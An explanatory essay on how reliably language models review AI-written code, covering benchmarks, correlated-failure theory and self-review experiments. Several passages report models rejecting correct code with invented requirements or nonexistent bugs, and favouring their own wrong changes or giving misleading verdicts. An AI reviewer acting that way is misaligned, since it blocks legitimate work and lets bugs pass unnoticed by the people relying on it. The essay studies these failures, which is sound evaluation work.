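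The results also depend on the prompt. When Jin and Chen asked for an explanation and a corrected version as well as a verdict, GPT-4o accepted almost none of the buggy solutions but rejected 87.9% of the correct ones in the same collection. Its J fell to about 0.12. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted in the same direction, but less far. Asking for a fix apparently leads a model to find faults even in correct code. However, asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient on one collection.

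Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, and 13% on a boundary error that did not exist. A reviewer that imagines a boundary error might report that the `>=` in the shop's corrected code is off by one. Such errors are common in real programs, so a programmer in a hurry could believe the report and reintroduce the bug.

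A model can correctly reject buggy code and still give a misleading explanation. GPT-4o graded the explanations the models gave for such rejections and found that they described the symptom accurately more than 90% of the time but identified the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. Gemini 2.0 Flash also contradicted itself in 147 answers. In 88% of those, it approved the code while describing a defect in it, so a pipeline that uses only the verdict would have accepted the code.

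To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen added a step that runs code. If a model rejected a solution and proposed a fix, software tested both versions and overturned the rejection when the original passed. The average false rejection rate in the largest collection fell from 69% to 29%, while false acceptances rose slightly in most cases. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the software used the tests that came with the collections, which was close to consulting the answer key. A team that already had such thorough tests would need the reviewer less.

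An earlier study by the same researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), shows why both rates are needed. It tested only correct solutions. On one collection, asking GPT-4o to compare the required behaviour with the actual behaviour raised the share it recognized as correct from 52% to 85%. Because the experiment included no buggy solutions, it could not show whether GPT-4o had become more accurate or just more likely to accept any code. With a plain yes-or-no prompt on that collection, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of correct solutions in this study but 26% in the later one, so these rates should be read with wide margins of error.

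### Measurements with one rate missing

Reviewing models did better in a security study, *Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026). Blain and Noiseux asked models to write code for security-sensitive tasks, then used a mathematical solver to prove that some of it was vulnerable. A typical proof was an input that makes a number too large for the space the program has reserved for it. They gave 89 of the vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70 of the 89, or 79%. GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18 programs, and Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own.

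So a model can recognize a mistake it made while writing code, at least if the request names the kind of problem to look for. Six conventional analysis tools did far worse on almost the same set of programs, together flagging 2 of 90. The founders of a company with a competing analysis tool made that comparison, but the count of 70 doesn't depend on how the other tools performed.

However, Blain and Noiseux showed the models only vulnerable programs, so they could not measure a false alarm rate. A model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. J would be 0.79 minus the share of safe programs that the models would flag. If that share were 10%, the reviewers would be very good, but at 70% they would be worse than Opus 5.5 in BOBA-Bench. The higher figure can't be ruled out, because a prompt that asks for faults can make models reject a lot of correct code.

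The same gap affects the best-known test on a large working project, the Linux kernel, which is the core of the Linux operating system. Sashiko, an open-source system built by developers at Google, reviews proposed changes to the kernel. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code, rather than writing it, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects.

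Linux kernel developers who fix a bug usually add a "Fixes:" tag naming the earlier change that caused it, which gives researchers a ready supply of changes that contained real bugs. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reported in March that Sashiko, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 53% of the bugs in a sample of 1,000 recent cases, up from a little over 30% a couple of months before. The improvement came from better models and better instructions. Some of the remaining bugs, such as certain performance problems, are nearly impossible to find by reading a change.

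Sashiko did much better than the lenient reviewers in BOBA-Bench, and on harder software. People had reviewed all 1,000 changes and missed every one of these bugs, so Sashiko would have added something to human review. But the sample can't support the project documentation's suggestion that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level. It contains only bugs that people missed, so human reviewers score zero by design. Bugs that people caught before a change was merged left no tag, so they are not in the sample, and Sashiko might have missed some of them.

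It is less clear how often Sashiko flags correct code. Its documentation puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks. That figure is the share of comments that are mistaken, not the share of correct changes that get flagged. Measuring that share would require a set of changes known to be free of bugs, which Gushchin asked other developers to help assemble.

Even the share of mistaken comments depends on what people count. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) reports that the kernel maintainer Andrew Morton wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of review for memory management, and cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes, who objected to the noise, replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment. For example, if ten reviews make three comments each, and six of those reviews find one real bug each, the hit rate is 60% per review but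 20% per comment. People also have to decide how to count a true comment about an old bug in nearby code, since it is useful but a poor reason to reject the change.

Developers of other parts of the kernel have been more welcoming to Sashiko. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, compares it with an automated testing service from Intel that developers tolerated because its reports were useful and it raised few false alarms. The team behind ext4, a widely used file system, decided to treat Sashiko the same way. Their experience is good evidence that Sashiko's comments are useful, but not that code is correct when Sashiko reports no problems.

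Still, the 53% figure limits how far people can treat Sashiko's silence as approval. Suppose 20% of changes contain a bug and Sashiko misses 47% of those bugs. If it never commented on correct changes, a change it didn't comment on would have about an 11% chance of containing a bug. If it commented on 30% of correct changes, the chance would be about 14%. If it commented on 53% of them, the chance would be 20%, the same as before the review.

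Commercial reviewers may catch less. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on software, looked up the leading entry on ReviewBench, GitHub's public benchmark for code review products. In early October, the leader was a version of Copilot code review. It found 26% of the confirmed problems in the test set, and 87.8% of its comments were correct. This is the pattern to expect from a product tuned for precision. The 26% is a share of problems, not of whole changes, so it doesn't translate directly into a false acceptance rate.

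### Ordinary changes

| Measurement | Code under review | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and Gupta | Finished changes by coding agents | 40–95% | 1–58% |
| Jin and Chen (2026), yes-or-no prompt | Short functions with known bugs | 2–40% | 25–75% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Models' own vulnerable programs | 21% | Not measured |
| Gushchin | Kernel changes with known bugs | 47% | Not measured |

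A team's changes will be a mixture of these kinds. Suppose half of its wrong changes are as hard to spot as those in BOBA-Bench, and the other half contain obvious mistakes that the reviewer accepts only 10% of the time. A reviewer like Opus 5.5 would then accept about 44% of the wrong changes overall, and its approval would lower the chance of a fault from 20% to about 11%. As writing agents get better at testing their own work, fewer obvious mistakes will reach the reviewer, and the same reviewer's approval will be weaker evidence that a change is correct.

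The share of wrong changes matters too. If only 5% are wrong, approval by Opus 5.5 at its BOBA-Bench rates lowers the chance that a change is wrong to 4.2%. The team could easily gain confidence in the reviewer because most approved changes would turn out fine, but nearly all of them would have been fine without the review. About seven out of eight rejected changes would be correct, so programmers would learn to ignore rejections.

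A team can estimate its own reviewer's error rates by running it, as the kernel developers did, on old changes that later needed a fix. It should mix in old changes that have worked well in use, and hide from the reviewer which are which. The share of the first group that the reviewer accepts estimates the false acceptance rate, at least for bugs that somebody eventually noticed. The share of the second group that it rejects roughly estimates the false rejection rate, since a few of those changes may contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

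## Why two models can make the same mistake

A reviewing model's average error rate doesn't show which mistakes it misses. If it tends to miss the same mistakes the writing model makes, its approval is weaker evidence of correct code than that rate suggests. Paranj's case against model review rests on this point. Multiplying two 5% failure rates to get 0.25% is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning the reviewing model is equally likely to fail on a case whether or not the writing model did.

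### Why separate work doesn't guarantee independence

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models, in a technique called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow. They considered the whole population of programs that people might write for a specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that fail on it. For the shop's discount, an order of exactly 100 is more difficult than an order of 50, because more programmers get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on a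 given input is its difficulty squared. Averaging this over all the inputs the program will meet gives:

P(both fail) = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The squared mean is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is positive unless every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens, so on average, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

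Suppose 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard, and a program fails on 1% of the easy inputs and 41% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 5%, as in Paranj's example. But two such programs both fail on 1.69% of inputs, even if neither programmer copied anything. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too. The second program still helps a lot, since 1.69% is much less than 5%. It would add almost nothing, as Paranj expects of a checking model, only if the two programs failed on nearly the same inputs.

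Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. An input may then have one difficulty for A and another for B:

P(both fail) = mean failure rate of A × mean failure rate of B + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the two models fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The theory allows either result, so a team can only find out which one applies to its models by measuring.

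### An author and a reviewer

Both formulas describe two programs doing the same job, whereas an author and a reviewer do different jobs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, took a step towards the second case. For each fault that a program might contain, they multiplied the chance that it is present by the chance that a check misses it. Applying the same arithmetic to a model that writes code and a model that reviews it is a further extension of the theory, and none of these papers tested it. For each task, let a be the chance that the author gets it wrong, and r the chance that the reviewer would approve the wrong code. Then:

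P(undetected error) = mean of a × mean of r + covariance of a and r

Here is a hypothetical project.

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Author errs | Reviewer misses an error | Task ends with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Hard | 10% | 65% | 90% | 58.5% |
| All | 100% | 11% | 27% | 6.75% |

If the two models' mistakes were independent, 11% × 27%, or 3.0%, of all tasks would end with an undetected error. The true figure is 6.75%, more than twice as high, and the hard tasks account for 87% of those errors.

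The 27% average gives every task equal weight, but the author makes most of its mistakes on hard tasks. The reviewer misses 61% of the mistakes the author makes. A team that tested the reviewer with bugs planted evenly across its tasks would measure a 27% miss rate and greatly underestimate its risk. Testing on the author's real mistakes would give the correct rate of undetected mistakes, which is about 6.75% (11% × 61%).

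A second review of the same kind doesn't help much. Even if its misses on any given task are independent of the first review's, undetected errors fall only from 6.75% to 5.4%, because most of the remaining errors are on hard tasks, where the second review also misses 90%. Multiplying the averages would have predicted 0.8%. Littlewood and colleagues proved that repeating a check never does better than multiplying the averages predicts, and that it does worse whenever some faults are harder for that check to find than others.

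Adding a different kind of check can work better than repeating the same kind. The same paper used data from an experiment in which students looked for faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Some students read the code and others tested it. In one program, testers nearly always missed a fault that most readers found (94% of testers missed it, against 15% of readers), while readers usually missed a different fault that most testers found. The covariance was −0.0381. A reader and a tester together would be expected to miss 17.9% of the faults, compared with 25.3% for two readers and 32.9% for two testers. If their misses were independent, the expected figure for a reader and a tester would be 21.7%. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.0040, but one reader and one tester still did better than two of either. Sixteen faults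 and a group of students are a small sample, but the data show that two mediocre checks can work well together if they tend to miss different faults.

The reviewer's chance of missing an error depends on the error as well as the task, but the table doesn't account for this. A hard task may allow several different mistakes, and a model reviewing its own kind of code may be worst at seeing the ones it is most likely to make. Measuring r on other authors' mistakes would then give too low a value, even if r were measured separately for each task.

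### Twenty-seven students

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to evaluate 15 conditions about the positions of radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a trusted program.

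Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 shared failures.

Which of the two universities the students attended made no obvious difference, since all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then appeared in programs from both. One of these faults involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

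### Forty-eight programs by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of students. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 models running in five agent products, and asked each model for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 did not fail on any of a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

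That comparison understates the overlap. Most of the 115 overlaps expected by chance involve one unusually bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Among the Rust programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected by chance.

The main cause was a confusion between two kinds of circle. Three of the 15 conditions require the program to work out whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the failures were concentrated in two of those conditions. The program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs found the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same for some triangles but can be very different when the points are almost in line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed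 radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

The error appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs. However, none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed.

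### What a majority vote can and cannot remove

Ron and colleagues also tested whether combining the programs would reduce failures. They formed every group of three, 17,296 in all, and took the majority's answer on each input. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a similar gain in the 1986 experiment, where groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

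So voting helps even when failures are correlated. It nearly eliminates mistakes that only one program makes, but hardly reduces the circle error, the most common shared mistake. The program that failed 10,469 times contributes 218 of the 387 average failures by itself, and the other two members of its group can outvote it. If 18 of the 48 programs have the circle error, a program picked at random has it 37.5% of the time. In a random group of three, at least two members have it 31% of the time, and the majority is then wrong.

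In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published a broader test. They used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They chose problems that were neither trivial nor hopeless for models, and dropped any program that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the possible benefit of voting a group achieved:

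effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

For example, if independence would have raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.95, and voting raised it only to 0.91, the effectiveness would be 0.43.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness, all groups | Effectiveness, one model only | Effectiveness, at least two models |
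|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for groups of five. Using more than one model clearly helped, changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt did almost nothing. The best-matched pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS by itself, so a team with access to it would have gained nothing by adding votes from weaker models.

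Agreement between models is weak evidence when a popular wrong answer exists, because a vote can select that answer. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, had ten small open models write and repair code, and compared several ways of choosing among the results. Choosing the programs most similar to the rest led to what they call a "popularity trap", because many models converge on the same plausible but wrong answer. Together, the models could solve up to 83% more problems than the best one alone, and choosing a varied set of candidates recovered up to 95% of that potential. But something else still has to determine which candidate in the set is right.

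### Hard tasks, ambiguous specifications and shared training data

Programs can fail together because the task is hard, because the specification is ambiguous, or because the models learned from the same data. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

Two models can make the same mistake because the specification is ambiguous. An author and a reviewer may both assume that the shop's 100 means before tax, and only the shop can say whether they are right. In their conclusion, Ron and colleagues blame weaknesses in the specification for most of the shared failures, but their detailed analysis describes the circle error as an implementation mistake. The detailed analysis is more convincing, because whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size has only one right answer. Knight and Leveson had rewritten their specification after earlier researchers ran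 into ambiguities in it, and they thought none of the shared faults came from the new version.

The specification in the agents' experiment is ambiguous about two conditions that compare angles, because it doesn't make clear which of two equivalent angles to use. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so it changed the result in some borderline cases. In those cases, a "failure" is little more than a disagreement with the reference program. Ambiguity can't fully explain correlated failures, though, because Nogueira and colleagues found many of them in contest problems with precise specifications.

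Difficulty is the better-supported explanation. The students in the 1980s also made mistakes on the geometry, though they hadn't learned from the data used to train today's models. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did so on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. But they calculated chance by assuming that every test in a group is equally hard, so their results can't separate a shared flaw in the models from the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some tests are harder for everyone.

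The difficulty of a task also depends on who does it. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared old programs written by people with new ones written by 14 models on three small programming problems. On one problem, about three-quarters of the tests each caused roughly 43% of the human programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of the programs by commercial models. On another, people mostly succeeded while models mostly failed, perhaps because the models got the output format wrong.

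Almeida and colleagues then looked at pairs of programs that fail only if both members fail, which resembles having an author and a reviewer. Pairs drawn from a single pool of model-written programs failed more often than they would have if their members failed independently, though pairing programs in different languages often narrowed the gap. Pairing a person's program with a model's usually gave a larger improvement than pairing two from the same pool, and for some groups of programs in one problem, the pairs did better than independence predicts. This is hopeful for human review of model code, but the people in the study were writing programs rather than reviewing them, and the most extreme improvements come from groups with very few faulty programs left.

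Shared training data is the hardest cause to isolate because none of these experiments varied it. Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, recalls that people taught in similar ways make similar errors, and suggests that different models may have a similar weakness. Agents from different companies made the circle error, which could have come from shared training data or from geometry that misleads anyone who doesn't think carefully.

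Groups from a single model achieved an effectiveness of about 0.25, while mixed groups achieved 0.44. Both worked from the same problems and specifications, so the difference must come from habits peculiar to each model. Nogueira and colleagues saw such habits when they read the faulty code. For example, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time on one problem, because they used a slow method when a fast one existed. But even the mixed groups lost more than half of the possible gain, so changing the model addresses only part of the problem.

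Programs can also fail in different ways because of the same mistake. On a problem about which values in a grid are connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Someone comparing only the test results would have overestimated how varied the programs were.

### Writing a mistake and failing to see it

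All of this evidence about models concerns writing code. Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues measured how often models produce the same faulty code, and didn't ask any of the models to review it. The evidence doesn't show that a model reviewing code will miss the mistakes it would have made itself, and there are reasons to doubt that it will.

A reviewer has the finished code in front of it and needs only one failing example. A model might use the circumcircle out of habit while writing 15 conditions at once. When it later reads only that function, it may think of three points that are almost in a line and notice that the function gives the wrong answer for them. Blain and Noiseux found that models flagged most of their own vulnerable programs when asked for a security review.

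A reviewer may also approve a mistake that it would never make itself, because the code looks reasonable and passes every test the reviewer thinks of. In BOBA-Bench, most reviewers accepted most of the wrong changes, although the model that wrote each one had also produced a correct change for the same request. The overlap between two models' coding mistakes is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often one will miss the other's mistakes.

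The cause of a mistake probably matters more than how often two models share it. A reviewer should catch a careless slip fairly easily, such as typing `>` for `>=` when the rule is clear. An error caused by a mistaken belief about geometry is likely to survive review if the reviewer holds the same belief. When the specification omits the answer, the reviewer may have no way to find it, especially if it receives less information than the author did.

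To find out how much protection a review adds, researchers would have to measure the covariance between the writing model's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate across tasks. They could have a model attempt each task many times to estimate how often it goes wrong, then give the wrong attempts to several reviewers, including the model that wrote them. If a reviewer misses errors most often on the tasks where the writing model makes them most often, the covariance is positive, and multiplying the two average rates underestimates how often errors get past both models. Experiments that keep the code the same and change only the reviewer come closest to this measurement.

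## Whether a fresh session or a different model helps

A team that wants an independent reviewer can use a fresh session, switch to a different model, or add reviewers. An author and a reviewer may make the same mistake because they share a conversation, a model's habits, an unclear request, or a task that is hard for everyone. Each option removes only some of these causes.

| Reviewer | Shared influence removed | Shared influence remaining |
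|---|---|---|
| Same session | None | The conversation, the model's habits, the request, the difficulty of the task |
| New session, same model | The conversation | The model's habits, the request, the difficulty |
| New session, different model | The conversation and the habits peculiar to the author's model | Habits that models have in common, the request, the difficulty |
| Several reviewers | Oversights peculiar to one reviewer | Oversights common to all of them, the request |

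### The same session

The easiest way to review code is to ask the agent that wrote it whether it is correct. UT Austin's slides give the example of an agent that has to stop a cache from leaking one customer's data to another. The agent edits the code, runs the tests and says the fix is correct. If it misunderstood the cause of the leak, that misunderstanding is still in the conversation, and any re-check starts from it.

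Models also judge code more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which rated such patches as more correct and less risky, and approved more of the insecure ones. The effect on approvals was strongest when the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, as it does when an agent reviews what it has just written.

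*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two directly and found little benefit from reviewing in a new session instead of the original one. Song used 30 texts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Ten were pieces of Python code, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1% and reviews in a new session 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

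The records behind these scores are doubtful. Song had no raw model output for the same-model reviews, only files into which another session had copied the findings. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so Song excluded that run and describes the rest as unverified. The design also makes any benefit of a new session hard to detect. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation contained no mistaken reasoning behind them that a new session could avoid.

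### A new session of the same model

Even in a new session, a model can still be much more lenient with its own code than with other models' code. In BOBA-Bench's anonymous reviews, Cuadron and Gupta found that the three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. But they were less often mistaken about their own correct changes, rejecting 14% to 34% of them, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'.

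These two shifts mostly cancel out in Youden's J. The GPT models could barely tell correct code from incorrect code when another model had written it, and they were not much worse with their own. They approved more of their own code, whether or not it was correct. A team that let one of them review its own code would see fewer false alarms and might take that for an improvement, even though more bugs would get through.

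Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong changes and 75% of other models' wrong changes. Suppose again that 20% of changes are wrong. Even if Opus 5.5 approved all of its own correct changes, its approval would lower the chance of a fault only from 20% to 18.5%. For other models' code, its approval would lower the chance to about 17%. GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 accepted their own wrong changes about 5 percentage points more often than other models', and the other four reviewers showed no clear difference.

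These reviewers weren't told who had written the code, so the difference probably came from something in the code itself, possibly its style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions to short Python problems. When only one solution had a docstring (a description at the top of a function), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose that one 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when both came from other models, and its preference for its own code nearly disappeared once the researchers standardized the style. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

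Another possibility is that the author and reviewer interpret an unclear request in the same way. A model would then approve code that follows its own interpretation and might reject code that follows another. That would produce both shifts in the GPT reviewers, and BOBA-Bench can't distinguish it from a preference for familiar style. However, *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or none of this leniency when four models revised text to satisfy instructions that a program could check.

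A second look may also achieve little because the model has already checked its work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models check answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more often an accepted answer was right than an average answer, which equals the reduction in the chance of a fault in the earlier formula. For the newer reasoning models, the gain was minimal when a model checked its own answers, larger when it checked those of a related model, and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. So using a different model from the same company may help only partly.

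Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of answers by DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers by two older families. If so, the remaining errors are ones that the model's own checking missed. The study included no programming tasks and its models are now old, but coding agents also test their work before they submit it, so the explanation may well apply to them.

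### What to tell the reviewer

When a team opens a new session for the review, UT Austin recommends giving the reviewer the recorded change, the acceptance criteria and read-only access to the project, but not the author's diagnosis. The original conversation contains the request, which the reviewer needs, but also the author's explanation, which can pass on a mistake.

Song also tested withholding the request from the reviewer. Without it, F1 rose by 2 to 3 percentage points for two weaker outside models and hardly changed for the strongest. Song didn't test whether the gains were more than chance, and one of them shrinks if failed sessions count as reviews with no findings. Many of the planted errors, such as false facts and contradictions, are visible without the request. But a reviewer needs the request to find a fault like the one in the shop's discount, and needs it in the original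 wording because the code author's summary might already read "more than 100".

### Checking the draft or solving the problem again

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, either the original draft or a corrected version, which was then run against hidden tests.

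| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

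GPT-5.5's score rose by 12.9 percentage points when it reviewed its own drafts and by 18.1 points when Claude reviewed them, so most of the improvement didn't require a different model.

Claude may have solved the problems afresh instead of checking the drafts. Working alone, it failed on only 10 of the 116 problems. If it had ignored the drafts and again failed on only 10, it would have solved at least 23 of the 33 problems that GPT-5.5 got wrong. It fixed 26, and its final total of 104 correct programs is close to the 106 it wrote alone. In at least one of the fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program.

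In the reverse pairing, GPT-5.5 made some use of Claude's drafts. It solved 83 problems alone, so starting over with the same success rate would have broken at least 23 of Claude's 106 correct drafts. It broke 13, so it probably kept or learned from many of the others. But it also discarded working code. On one problem about medians, it rebuilt a correct program around a different data structure, and the new version failed. The overall drop in correct solutions is only narrowly significant and depends on 16 problems where the result changed.

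The reviewers never had to say whether a draft was correct, and Xiang and colleagues didn't measure how often drafts were rewritten. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to intervene. In the table, Claude left 7 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts wrong, so if returning a draft unchanged counts as approval, it approved at most 21% of them, and fewer if some of the seven were failed repairs. That is far better than the 77% that Opus 5.5 accepted in BOBA-Bench, but Xiang and colleagues used self-contained problems, which a reviewer can check by solving them again. Doing that is much easier than rebuilding a change to a large project.

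A team with access to both models would have done best by having Claude write the code and skipping the review. With this approach, 91.4% of programs were correct, at $0.23 per problem, compared with 89.7% at $0.44 when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts.

In a small experiment with two cheap models, the blogger clementzach measured bug finding and bug fixing separately. A model's odds of spotting a bug were about a third lower in its own code than in the other model's. But after repairs, the code was wrong about equally often whichever model had reviewed it, because reviews rarely turned a failing program into a working one.

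### A second review from the same model or another

In Song's main result, one Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors. Adding a second Claude review brought the total to 64 (42.7%). Adding a GPT-5.4 review instead brought it to 85 (56.7%).

GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts where every session worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair found 76, a difference that could be chance. Song acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a different model from that of a more capable one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter outside model, scored no higher than Claude in a new session.

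Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. They shared 65 misses out of 150 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. Three runs of the Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the best run. An automatic matcher gave credit for any finding that cited the right line, even if it described a different problem. The matcher also searched for Korean keywords, while most of the Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit.

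Only a third of the texts were code, and the ranking was different on those. Claude in a new session scored an F1 of 40.7%, ahead of every outside reviewer. GPT-5.4 scored at most 37.2%. It found slightly more of the errors in code than Claude did (40.0% against 36.7%) but raised more false alarms. Song attributed about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real tool or feature didn't exist.

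### Several reviewers together

Adding reviewers helps most when they find different defects. Researchers often measure this by overlap, the number of defects that both reviewers found divided by the number that either found. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) reports a median overlap of 0.37 between models from different companies. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 were found by only one model. Stone, an independent researcher, took the data from 18 pieces of work at one software organization. Two to four models had reviewed each piece.

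These figures can't show how complete such a panel is. The lists of confirmed defects come almost entirely from the models' own findings, so a bug that every model missed isn't on them. That is why the five companies' models together reach 100%. Stone acknowledges this and treats each model's recall, which was 47% to 64% for all but one, as an upper limit. Claude models were among the reviewers, and a Claude model also helped draft the lists, which a person then reviewed.

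Stone recommends adding a second company's model because average coverage rises from 33.6% with one company to 57.1% with two. But this calculation divides each company's finds by all 154 defects, including those in work its models never reviewed. Google's model found 6 of the 39 defects in the work it reviewed (15%), but the average counts this as 6 of 154 (4%). Part of the rise therefore comes from reviewing more work, and the benefit of a second opinion on the same code is probably smaller than the full rise.

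Low overlap doesn't prove that the models differ, either, because two reviews by the same model also disagree. Stone had no repeated reviews to compare. In Song's experiment, two sessions of one model had an average overlap of 0.52 to 0.62, while Claude and an outside model had 0.37 to 0.46. Changing the model reduced the overlap, but most of the disagreement was already present between sessions of the same model. *AACR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code review, also shows little overlap between models, with many valid comments that only one model made and just 11 that three models made.

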